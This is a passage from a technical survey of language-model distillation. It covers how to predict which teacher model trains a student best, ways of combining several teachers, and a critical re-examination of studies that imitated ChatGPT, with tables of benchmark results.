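| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |

A teacher with only 4 billion parameters was the best for two of these students and within a point of the best for the other two. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 for every student except the Llama, which agrees with the OpenThoughts result. OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models were poor teachers despite their high scores.

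Yang and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how well a teacher's own score predicts its students' scores. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.49 for the 14-billion-parameter student and almost zero for the 3-billion-parameter one. The teacher's number of parameters was almost unrelated to its students' scores, with an average correlation of 0.01.

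These results are more reliable than Li's, because each figure averages three training runs and the training was much longer. Qwen3-235B-Thinking was a much worse teacher than the 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, but the length of its traces may partly explain this. It wrote the longest traces of the six teachers in a later experiment, and the students had to finish their answers within about 32,000 tokens, so some answers that copied its style may have reached the limit before they were complete.

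### Predicting which teacher will work

If neither size nor score identifies the best teacher, a developer can train a student on each candidate's answers and compare the results. This takes a lot of compute, so several groups have looked for a measure that predicts the outcome in advance. Each measure uses the probabilities that the student, before training, gives to the teacher's text.

Xu's team proposed the compatibility-adjusted reward:

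$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1+\beta L}$$

Here r is the average score that the teacher's answers get from a reward model, which is trained to rate answers as people would. L is the untrained student's average loss on those answers, and β, which is set to 3, controls how much the loss counts. If one teacher's answers earn a reward of 10 with a loss of 0.5, its CAR is 10/2.5 = 4.0. A teacher with a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.3 has a CAR of 9/1.9 = 4.7, so it ranks higher.

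The measure ranked the teachers well, with an average correlation of 0.889 between predicted and actual order. But the reward alone reached 0.871, so the adjustment for compatibility added very little. With a weaker reward model, the adjustment lowered the average slightly, from 0.804 to 0.798. A good reward model therefore seems to be enough to rank teachers for chat models, though that may be partly because a model also scores the answers in the tests.

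For reasoning traces, a low loss is a poor guide, because the most familiar text has little to teach. Yang's team wanted traces that surprise the student without being strange to it, and proposed the rank-surprisal ratio:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\,100)}{\sum_k -\log \pi_S(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The rank of a token is its place in the student's list of likely next tokens, so the student's first choice has rank 1. The term in the denominator is the token's surprisal, the quantity that the training loss adds up. Ranks are capped at 100 because a few tokens far down the list would otherwise dominate the sum. A low ratio is good. It means the student gave the teacher's tokens low probabilities but still ranked them near the top of its list.

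Suppose three teachers each write four tokens, and the student gives them these probabilities and ranks:

| Teacher's text | Probabilities | Ranks | Sum of ranks | Sum of surprisals | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 5 | 1.64 | 3.1 |
| New but plausible | 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 4.09 | 2.0 |
| Strange | 0.8, 0.2, 0.01, 0.001 | 1, 2, 18, 153 | 121 | 13.35 | 9.1 |

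Selecting by loss alone would give the familiar text, while selecting by the ratio gives the second. In the third row, the rank of 153 counts as 100.

Real teachers differ much less than this, but the pattern is similar. The main text gives figures for six teachers of the student Qwen2.5 7B. Magistral-Small's traces had the lowest average surprisal, 0.55, and the student scored 47.6 after training on them. GPT-OSS-20B's traces had the highest, 1.36, and the student scored 42.7. The best of the six teachers was Qwen3-8B, whose traces had an average surprisal of 0.65 and led to a score of 52.0. Among these three teachers, a lower ratio went with a higher score, with ratios of 2.89 for Qwen3-8B, 3.09 for Magistral and 3.83 for GPT-OSS.

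Across all 11 teachers, the ratio's correlation with student scores averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone and 0.59 for rank alone. Computing the ratio for 5,000 traces with a 7-billion-parameter student takes less than an hour on one chip, while training on them takes about seven hours on eight. The 0.86 may somewhat overstate how well the ratio predicts scores, since it falls to 0.70 when the limit is 50 instead of 100. Yang's team have tested the ratio only on traces for mathematics problems.

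They then used the ratio to choose between six teachers, using only 200 traces from each. This method picked the best teacher for three of the five students, and the other two scored 1.4 and 1.8 points lower than they would have with their best teacher. However, it picked Qwen3-30B-Thinking for every student, and that model also had the highest score of its own, so a developer who simply took the strongest of the six would have made the same choice. The ratio was more useful for finding a second teacher, because it didn't lead to the 235-billion-parameter model, which had the second-highest score but was a poor teacher.

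A newer measure needs even less text. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, ask each teacher to explain in its own words what a problem is asking. They then measure the untrained student's loss on the first 100 tokens:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}_j\left[L^{100}(x_j, y_{ij})\right]$$

In this formula, y_ij is teacher i's restatement of problem j, and the average is over all problems. The teacher with the lowest rephrasing loss should be the best. The idea is that if the student already fits the teacher's way of writing, training can focus on the mathematics.

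Jin and colleagues tested this with one student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained on six teachers' solutions to the same 1,000 problems. They report that students scored worse as the rephrasing loss rose, but they only plot the losses and give no correlation. They do give figures for a simpler measure, the student's loss on the opening of each teacher's solution, which failed:

| Teacher | Loss on opening of solution | Student's average score |
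|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 1.30 | 43.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 1.83 | 37.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1.00 | 24.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.35 | 14.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.77 | 14.5% |

The two Gemma models had almost the same loss, but their students' scores were nearly 10 points apart. Jin's team point out that most reasoning models begin by restating the problem, while Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 start solving it immediately. The openings are therefore comparable only if every teacher gets the same request to rephrase the problem. They also argue that a developer shouldn't select the reasoning itself for low loss, because unfamiliar steps are often the most valuable. Yang's team had the same worry about surprisal.

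A test with six teachers and one student can't show much about a measure's reliability. The lowest scores also look like the result of failed training. After 1,000 solutions from Qwen3.6-27B, the student solved no AIME problems from 2024 or 2025, although the OpenThoughts researchers had measured it at 15.0% and 8.0% before any training. A longer run might have changed the order of the teachers. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus also ranked second of six here but last of 11 for every student in Yang's experiments, including the base version of this student.

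QwQ-32B is the only teacher that did well in all three studies. Most of the students were Qwen models from the same company, which may have helped. But that can't be the whole reason, since Qwen3.6-27B also comes from that company.

### When strength helps

Strength matters most when the weaker teacher often fails at the task. When all the teachers can do the task, the way they write matters more than their strength. A teacher's failures leave the student with fewer correct answers to learn from, and probably none for the hardest questions. This explains the results on word sorting and brackets, and it may also explain why strength mattered so little in Yang's experiments. All 11 of those teachers solved between 78% and 86% of the training problems, so the best produced only about 1.1 times as many correct answers as the worst. That is well below the ratio of 1.3 at which Kajitsuka's team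 started to see a clear advantage.

Larger students also benefit more from strong teachers. In Li's experiments, the 32-billion-parameter student scored almost 14 points higher when trained on long solutions than on short ones. Among Yang's students, the 14-billion-parameter model's results depended most on the teacher's score. A developer training a student of up to about 3 billion parameters has good reason to include a small teacher among the candidates. In on-policy distillation, too, a higher-scoring teacher can fail to teach a student anything.

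A teacher's overall score is also a poor guide to whether it is strong at the particular job. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to write a short summary of each news article and choose five labels for it, such as tone and urgency. Three teachers each produced training answers for the same 401 articles. They were the 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, Meta's ordinary chat model of the same size, and a commercial service that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and added its own synthetic examples.

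Three judge models scored the results on 93 new articles. The summary score is the share of eight checks that a summary passed. The last column shows how often the student's summary of a short article was faithful to the article.

| Teacher | Teacher's summaries | Student's summaries | Student's labels | Faithful on short articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.3% | 47.9% | 64% |
| DeepSeek's 8B reasoning model | 88.6% | 75.1% | 55.3% | 55% |
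| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 56.9% | 57.8% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-120b service | not reported | 71.0% | 66.3% | 36% |

The reasoning model wrote much better summaries than the ordinary Llama, and its student closed 58% of the gap with its teacher. The ordinary Llama's student closed 5% of a much smaller gap. Both students were trained only on the finished answers, without any reasoning. Chaganti concludes that the teacher's reasoning training made the difference, but the experiment shows more directly that a teacher with better summaries produces a student with better summaries. On the labels, the two 8-billion-parameter teachers were equally good and their students performed similarly.

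The gpt-oss-120b service produced the best labels, but its larger model may not be the reason, because the service also added training examples and Chaganti ran it only once. It was the worst on short articles, where students tended to invent details to fill out the summary. Only 22 articles were short, so the differences in the last column are uncertain. On all 93 articles, the ordinary Llama's students were faithful 78% of the time and the reasoning model's 73%, not a significant difference.

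Chaganti therefore recommends choosing a model separately for each part of the job. For the tone label, it was better not to use a teacher. Prompting the untrained student with two or three examples gave 75% accuracy, compared with 34% after training on the reasoning model's answers.

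## Combining answers from several teachers

Different teachers are good at different things, so a developer may want to train one student on answers from two or more of them. The simplest way to mix teachers is to put all their answers into one training set and shuffle them. The student that minimises the average loss then matches the weighted average of the teachers' distributions:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(y\mid x)=\sum_k \alpha_k\,p_k(y\mid x)$$

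Here p_k(y|x) is the probability that teacher k writes answer y to prompt x, and α_k is the share of the training answers that came from teacher k.

Averaging can lead to wrong answers even if every teacher is always right. Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 apples between them, Alice has 4 more than Bob, and the question is how many Alice has. One teacher always lets x be Alice's apples, writes x + (x − 4) = 10 and answers 7. The other always lets x be Bob's apples, writes x + (x + 4) = 10, finds that x is 3 and adds 4 to get 7. Each teacher wrote half the training answers. The table shows what happens if the student learns how often each line occurs but not which lines belong together.

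| x stands for | Equation | Share of training answers | Share of student's answers | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's apples | x + (x − 4) = 10 | 50% | 25% | 7 |
| Alice's apples | x + (x + 4) = 10 | 0% | 25% | 3 |
| Bob's apples | x + (x + 4) = 10 | 50% | 25% | 7 |
| Bob's apples | x + (x − 4) = 10 | 0% | 25% | 11 |

Half of this student's answers start in one teacher's style and continue in the other's, and all of those are wrong.

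A student that matched the weighted average exactly would avoid this mistake. After it has written the opening y_{<t}, the weight it should give to teacher k is

$$w_k=\frac{\alpha_k\,p_k(y_{<t}\mid x)}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,p_j(y_{<t}\mid x)}$$

which is the share of training answers with that opening that came from teacher k. In the example, both weights start at one half. Once the student has written that x stands for Alice's apples, the weight of the teacher that does the same rises to 1. The student therefore has to work out from its own text which teacher it is imitating. Even a small model can probably do this over two lines of algebra. It is likely to be harder with habits that only show over thousands of tokens, such as how often a teacher checks its work.

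### Labelling each answer by its source

If every training prompt includes a label for the teacher that wrote the answer, the student doesn't have to guess which teacher to imitate. It learns each teacher's distribution separately, and the developer chooses a label when using the finished model. OpenChat, a chat model from 2023, was trained with such labels on about 6,000 conversations with GPT-4 and ten times as many with the weaker GPT-3.5. Its developers gave the GPT-4 conversations more weight in training and always used the GPT-4 label with the finished model.

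Labels don't always keep two styles apart. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on long traces from DeepSeek-R1 with one label and short solutions from NuminaMath with another. They compared this with training on either kind alone. Each training set had 80,000 examples, and the mixed one had five long traces for every four short solutions.

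| Training set | Label in the test | MATH500 | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long traces only | Long | 86.7% | 4,341 |
| Mixed | Long | 86.1% | 4,539 |
| Short solutions only | Short | 53.1% | 430 |
| Mixed | Short | 77.4% | 2,971 |

With the long label, the mixed student did almost as well as the student trained only on long traces, although it had seen little more than half as many of them. With the short label, it wrote answers seven times as long as those of the student trained only on short solutions, and they were full of words such as "wait". This raised its accuracy, but it meant that the label did not keep the answers short. The long style affected short-label answers much less on AIME 2024, where they averaged 854 tokens, compared with 583 for the student trained only on short solutions. The styles also separated better when the training set was larger, and when the long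 and short answers came from different questions.

It can also be unclear which label to use for a new question. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which every solution is correct and labelled, but each teacher answers only some of the questions. The student can learn to imitate each teacher on that teacher's questions, but may fail on the rest. They proved that even with only two teachers, no efficient algorithm can always do better than guessing, unless certain cryptographic problems are easier than most experts believe. The difficulty disappears if it is easy to tell from the question which teacher would have answered it.

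They also prove that a small set of solutions from one source can be enough to learn from even where a much larger mixture without source labels is not. Their proofs cover worst cases and predictors far simpler than a language model. The proofs show that a mixture can be hard to learn from even when every answer is correct, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Five ways to combine teachers

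Researchers have combined teachers in five main ways:

- pooling whole sets of answers
- mixing long or difficult solutions with easier ones
- training in stages, with different answers in each
- sending each kind of task to the teacher that does it best
- having several teachers contribute to a single answer

The best-known early test of pooling is *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the 2023 study that introduced the Tulu models. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA models on 12 sets of instructions and answers, some written by people and some by OpenAI's models. No single set was best at everything. Worked reasoning examples helped most with arithmetic, for instance, and ShareGPT conversations helped most with open-ended chat. A mixture had the best average score. But the sets differed in their questions as well as in the source of their answers, so the study doesn't show that the number of teachers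 mattered.

Simple pooling gives each teacher the same weight on every question. *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead collects answers from all the teachers and recalculates their weights for each question during training. An answer gets more weight if it raises the student's probability of the correct result, if it resembles the other teachers' answers, and if the student's loss on it is low.

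This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student from 77.2% to 82.7% on MATH500 and from 30.3% to 46.4% on GPQA Diamond. Cui and colleagues also trained the student with five other methods. All five lowered its score on StrategyQA, a test of everyday reasoning outside mathematics, while their own method raised it by 4 points. The methods differ in their training losses as well as in how they use teachers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having several teachers.

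### Mixing hard and easy solutions

Li and colleagues, who found that small students often did better with short solutions or a small teacher, also tested a mixture called Mix Distillation. It combines one part hard solutions (either long traces or a large teacher's solutions) with four parts easy ones. The students trained on solutions to the same 7,500 problems as before, and the scores are averages over the same five mathematics tests.

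| Training solutions | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Large teacher only | 39.7 | 32.8 |
| Small teacher only | 39.4 | 31.2 |
| Large and small teacher, 1 : 4 | 45.8 | 34.7 |
| Long traces only | 40.3 | 32.5 |
| Short solutions only | 43.4 | 33.1 |
| Long and short, 1 : 4 | 45.9 | 35.1 |

Each student scored higher when trained on either mixture than on either of that mixture's components alone. Li and colleagues also varied the share of hard solutions for the Qwen student, and its average score was highest at one fifth for both kinds of mixture. They measured these averages on the same five tests, so the highest scores probably overstate the benefit of mixing somewhat.

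Much of the gain also comes from small tests. The Qwen student scored 6.1 points higher with the two teachers than with the large one alone, but 3.5 of those points come from three AIME problems and three AMC problems. The rise on MATH, from 57.5% to 65.8%, is better evidence because that test is much larger. However, the small teacher was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the same model as the student, so the best mixture was mostly the student's own correct solutions, with some from a 72-billion-parameter model.

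In *MI-Distillation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried both mixtures again on the same two students, training for three epochs instead of two. They averaged scores across seven tests and repeated each test to measure how much the scores varied.

| Training solutions | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Short solutions only | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Long traces only | 32.3 | 27.7 |
| Long and short, 1 : 4 | 34.6 | 28.6 |
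| Large and small teacher, 1 : 4 | 39.1 | 31.5 |
| Long traces introduced gradually | 34.1 | 26.5 |
| Best trace from blended teachers | 40.2 | 32.9 |

This time, adding long traces to short solutions made both students worse. Mixing a large and a small teacher still did better than short solutions alone, but only by about a point, and most of the differences on individual tests were within the normal variation between runs. Lan and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens, about half the original limit, which probably hurt students that had learned to write long answers. Even so, the large gains from Mix Distillation seem unreliable.

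The last row of the table uses another kind of mixture, which blends the teachers' weights instead of their answers:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{long}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{short}}$$

This requires two open models with the same architecture, and Lan and colleagues used QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They generated solutions with five values of λ. For each problem, they kept the correct solution that best balanced being new to the student with being plausible to it, a criterion similar to the rank-surprisal ratio. The selection seems to matter more than the blending. On MATH500, the Qwen student scored 66.2% with a solution selected for each problem, between 58.7% and 63.5% with a single value of λ for all problems, and 62.2% with short solutions alone.

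Very small students may not benefit at all. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on solutions from blended teachers, using three pairs of teachers and six values of λ. In 41 of the 54 combinations, the student did worse than before training. Blending also didn't reliably give a style halfway between the two teachers. For one pair, the share of solutions with a separate thinking section fell by 90 percentage points when λ went from 0.2 to 0.4.

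A developer can also mix answers with and without reasoning from a single teacher. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 of DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from many subjects. In one version, they kept R1's full reasoning only for questions on which R1 and an ordinary Llama model disagreed, and used just R1's final answer for the rest. The student scored 38.9% on GPQA Diamond with full reasoning in 36% of the examples, compared with 37.6% with full reasoning in all of them. Random mixtures did no better than full reasoning in all examples. The selective mixture's gain amounts to only two or three more correct answers, but it suggests that at least some of the benefit of mixing comes from matching the length of the answer to the difficulty of the question, which doesn't require a second teacher.

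### Training in stages

Orca's developers trained it on 5 million answers from ChatGPT and then on 1 million from GPT-4. On a set of school and professional entrance exams, it averaged 4.5 points more than a version trained on GPT-4's answers alone. The developers suggested that ChatGPT's easier answers had prepared Orca for GPT-4's. But Orca also trained on six times as many examples as the other version, which could explain the whole gain.

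Training in stages can help a student keep two answer styles separate. Wang and colleagues trained a student on long traces first and then on the labelled mixture. With 20,000 examples, its answers with the short label averaged 870 tokens on MATH500, compared with 2,214 when all the data was shuffled together from the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that a student learns when to reason more easily once it can already reason, but they haven't tested this explanation directly.

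Learning from one teacher after another can also overwrite the student's earlier behaviour when the teachers plan in incompatible ways. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) reports this from experiments with on-policy distillation in three artificial environments (electronic assembly, fantasy alchemy and livestock farming), each with its own specialist teacher.

### A different teacher for each task

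A developer can also send each kind of task to a specialist teacher, for example mathematics to one and conversation to another. This fits Chaganti's finding that the best teacher for summaries was not the best for labels. It should also avoid much of the difficulty shown in Joshi's proofs, because the student can usually tell a mathematics problem from a casual request.

The most recent work uses on-policy distillation, with a different teacher scoring the student's answers for each kind of task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a student with one teacher for agentic tasks, such as programming with tools, and another for alignment, meaning how the model behaves towards users. The student broadly recovered the abilities of both, with some gaps, and did better than the stronger teacher on tests where both teachers had trained it. The developers worried that it might reason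 well only when a prompt looked like the agentic teacher's training data. To check, they put hard reasoning problems into conversational prompts and found no significant drop in performance.

A student with several specialist teachers can fall short of them, but conflicts between the teachers over words that all tasks share are unlikely to be the main reason. *Open-MOPD* (2026) had teachers for mathematics, programming and instruction following score the same text, and counted a token as a conflict if one teacher gave it more than about 2.7 times the probability that another did. Such tokens were rare, and removing or replacing them made training worse.

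### Building one answer from several teachers

Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Stepwise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, had three teachers write each solution together. The teachers were QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The method, CoRD, works as follows:

1. Each teacher proposes the next step of the solution.
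2. A scoring model reads the solution so far with each proposal added, and calculates how probable the known correct answer now is.
3. The software keeps the four best partial solutions.
4. The teachers continue from these until a solution is complete.

For a correct answer A with M tokens, the score of a partial solution τ is

$$S(\tau)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(a_m\mid \tau, a_{<m})\right)$$

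If the answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √0.36 = 0.6.

The experiment includes a rare controlled comparison of one teacher with three. The students had all trained on R1's answers already, and each then trained on solutions to the same 817 problems. The teachers generated the same number of candidate solutions in both cases. The single teacher was QwQ-32B, the best of the three on its own. Yun and colleagues also tested two alternatives to CoRD. One used the same score to choose the best complete solution, and the other had a GPT model merge complete solutions into one. The scores are averages over AIME 2024 and 2025.

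| Training solutions | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 59.4 | 62.7 | 39.2 |
| Best complete solution, one teacher | 48.0 | 63.6 | 68.5 | 41.1 |
| Best complete solution, three teachers | 49.4 | 61.4 | 68.6 | 36.1 |
| Built step by step, one teacher | 50.7 | 66.5 | 70.1 | 44.1 |
| Built step by step, three teachers | 53.2 | 68.6 | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| Merged afterwards, three teachers | 6.1 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 0.6 |

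Choosing among complete solutions from three teachers was no better overall than choosing among QwQ's alone, and it left the Llama student worse than before training. With CoRD, in which the teachers build solutions together step by step, using three teachers instead of one added 2 to 5 points for every student. But for three of the four students, CoRD had about half of its advantage over choosing complete solutions even with QwQ as the only teacher, so that half came from searching step by step.

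When trained on answers from three teachers, the 32-billion-parameter student scored slightly higher than any of them. It beat the best teacher by 0.7 points on the 2024 test and 2.3 points on the 2025 test, which is less than one problem in each case.

Merging complete solutions worked very badly, even though 91% of the merged solutions had the correct answer. The GPT model had to combine almost 30,000 tokens of reasoning, and it often produced a short summary that left out most of the checking and changes of approach. Using a stronger model for the merging barely helped. The poor result resembles one from OpenThoughts, in which cutting self-correction from the traces halved the student's score.

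CoRD also depends heavily on the scoring model, which was normally QwQ-32B. With the weakest of the three teachers as scorer, the 32-billion-parameter student ended up slightly worse than before training. CoRD needs a known correct answer to every training problem. Generating its solutions took about 70% more time than choosing among complete ones, but choosing from twice as many complete solutions still didn't match CoRD's results.

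### More teachers or better examples

Adding sources can look helpful on average even when some of them do harm. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, showed this with a single teacher, GPT-5-mini, which wrote eight kinds of question and answer about the same scientific papers. Each student trained on 6,000 examples, divided equally among one or more kinds, and was tested on a kind it had not seen. For Qwen3-32B, the choice of kinds in the mixture explained 77% of the variation in scores, while the number of kinds explained 11%.

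Suppose three sources change a student's score by +6, +1 and −4 points. The average is +1, so larger mixtures tend to do better, but the best mixture leaves out the third source. In the experiment, training on all seven other kinds of question raised accuracy on multi-step questions from 20% to 22%, while leaving out three of those kinds raised it to 34%. The same reasoning should apply to teachers. However, a comparison that changes both the teachers and the questions can't show which made the difference.

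A second model can also help choose the training questions, even if it writes none of the answers. In another experiment, Li, Emad and colleagues selected questions on which R1 and the ordinary Llama model disagreed, as a way of finding difficult ones, and trained the student only on R1's full answers to them. Compared with random questions, this raised the Llama student's average on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge by 1.2 points with 10,000 examples and 1.6 points with 100,000, but lowered it by 1.8 points with 500,000.

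## What imitating ChatGPT changed: style, instruction following and factual accuracy

LMSYS claimed that Vicuna, its $300 model, had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. If that were true, anyone could copy most of OpenAI's work for very little money. To get the figure, LMSYS asked both models 80 questions and had GPT-4 mark each answer out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

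The percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because even a poor model scores fairly high on this scale. In another comparison, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA base model, which had not been trained to answer questions, got 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74%. Vicuna's total also depended on its opponent, rising to 704 against Alpaca. LMSYS added that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code.

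### High ratings and flat test scores

Gudibande and colleagues tested the claim by training their own imitations of ChatGPT. For broad imitation, they combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. For task-specific imitation, they showed ChatGPT a few questions from Natural Questions at a time and had it write 6,000 similar ones, with answers of a few words. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on datasets ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

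About 70 crowd workers then compared the broad imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings were similar but favored ChatGPT slightly more often. Imitators built on larger base models got higher ratings, but adding more imitation data soon stopped helping.

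The researchers also gave the students MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval, a set of programming problems that software checks by running the code. Broad imitation improved none of these scores, and some of them fell. The results for Natural Questions show how much the choice of training data mattered:

| Student | Training data | Score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | – |
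| LLaMA 7B | Broad | 10 | −50% |
| LLaMA 7B | Task-specific | 22 | 36% |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | – |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad | 15 | −45% |
| LLaMA 13B | Task-specific | 27 | 64% |
| ChatGPT (teacher) | – | 31 | – |

The larger student gained 7 of the 11 points (64%) that separated it from ChatGPT when trained on task-specific data, but lost 5 points when trained on broad data. It probably made the gain by learning to give short, direct answers using facts that LLaMA already contained, rather than by acquiring 64% of ChatGPT's extra knowledge, because only a few of the 6,000 training questions could have had the same answers as test questions.

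### What the students copied

To measure style, Gudibande and colleagues compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also compared two ChatGPT answers to each prompt, which gives a rough upper limit, since even ChatGPT doesn't answer the same way twice. The last column applies the gap-closed measure to the student trained on 150 million tokens:

| Measure of style | LLaMA | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again | Gap closed |
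|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The student closed between 77% and 100% of the gap in style, most of it within the first 20 million tokens.

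In one of the paper's examples, the imitator gave a well-organized but factually wrong answer to a question about how actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method, improves on the older REINFORCE. ChatGPT explained that actor-critic adds a second network, the critic, which estimates how good a situation is and so makes learning more stable. The imitator wrote an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but its list claimed that REINFORCE has a separate critic for each action, when it has none. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject could easily have preferred this answer. The researchers had removed prompts about code because crowd workers could not judge the answers reliably.

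*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's ratings also depend on qualities other than accuracy. GPT-4 compared answers from the paper's LLaMA students with those of text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher. A student's win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in its answers. A 13-billion-parameter student trained on ShareGPT won 70.5% of the time, while a 65-billion-parameter one trained on a broader mixture won 61.8%. Yet the larger student solved more of the GSM8K problems, 59.0% compared with 27.0%.

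Still, some of the improvement in the ratings was substantive. The base models often ignored the request, while the imitation models stayed on task. This makes a model much more useful even if it has gained no new knowledge.

### Problems with the imitation study

The scores on Natural Questions are less reliable than they look because they count only exact matches. Software checks whether the answer is on a list of accepted answers, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. If the list has "1995", the answer "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" is marked wrong.

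Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They gave text-davinci-003 a sample of 301 questions from the same test and had people check the answers:

| Prompt | Exact match | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| 64 sample questions and answers first | 33.9% | 75.8% |

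Showing the model the expected format raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its real accuracy by only 4. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found a similar mismatch between the two measures for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The broad imitators had trained on long, conversational answers, so format alone could explain their loss of 5 to 7 points on Natural Questions. It could also explain the gain from task-specific training. Sample answers in the prompt would have reduced the problem, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the prompt included three or none. The minus 45% figure is therefore weak evidence that the student lost knowledge, though there is no evidence that it gained any.

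Exact matching doesn't affect MMLU or HumanEval, but the training may have been poor. It lasted only one epoch, which later studies found too short for reasoning traces and, less clearly, for ordinary answers. The paper also gives a learning rate 100 times the one Wang and colleagues used for LLaMA models of the same sizes. If this isn't a misprint, it could have damaged the students. It would have affected the broad imitators most, because the rate rose gradually over the first 1,000 updates. At 32 examples per update, one pass over the 6,000 task-specific questions takes fewer than 200 updates, so those students stayed well below the full rate.

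Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on ShareGPT for two epochs at the lower learning rate. In the table, BBH is the set of hard reasoning tasks, and TyDiQA has factual questions in 11 languages, asked here without a source text.

| Test | Before | After ShareGPT | ChatGPT | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, no examples in the prompt | 42.3 | 49.3 | 67.9 | 27% |
| MMLU, five examples | 46.4 | 47.7 | 69.9 | 6% |
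| GSM8K | 14.5 | 27.0 | 76.0 | 20% |
| BBH | 39.3 | 40.4 | 66.1 | 4% |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 16.2 | 16.1 | 72.2 | 0% |
| TyDiQA | 11.5 | 7.1 | 20.0 | −52% |

These results mostly support the imitation study. Putting five examples in the prompt raised the base model's MMLU score by more than half as much as training did, so much of the gain from training must have come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Gudibande and colleagues always included five examples, which helps explain why they saw no gain. The drop on TyDiQA may also be partly due to format, or the student may have forgotten some of its other languages.

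GSM8K is the main exception, since the student's score nearly doubled even though the prompt already contained eight worked examples. This suggests that the student learned something about arithmetic from ShareGPT beyond format. But the 7-billion-parameter student's score on the same test fell from 10.0 to 9.5.

### Better imitation data

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would need a far larger and more varied training set, and that developers would do better to improve their base models. Wang and colleagues agreed that the existing sets left students well short of ChatGPT. But because each set improved different skills, they expected significant gains from imitation data that covered enough of those skills.

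Their best mixture raised LLaMA 13B to 40.5% on GSM8K, closing 42% of the gap to ChatGPT. But the mixture also contained human-written data, and training on human-written worked solutions alone raised the student to 40.0%. The arithmetic gain therefore shows that training on worked solutions helps, but not that it helps to have ChatGPT write them.

Orca, trained on millions of explained answers, beat Vicuna by a wide margin on BBH, which is stronger evidence for imitation. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA could therefore learn more from a teacher than the imitation study had found. But Orca needed roughly the enormous training set that Gudibande and colleagues had called for, so it doesn't support the original hope that a few hundred dollars would be enough.

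Part of the gap may also not be real. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that ChatGPT might have been trained on some of the test questions, which would raise its score and make every student seem to have closed less of the gap.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

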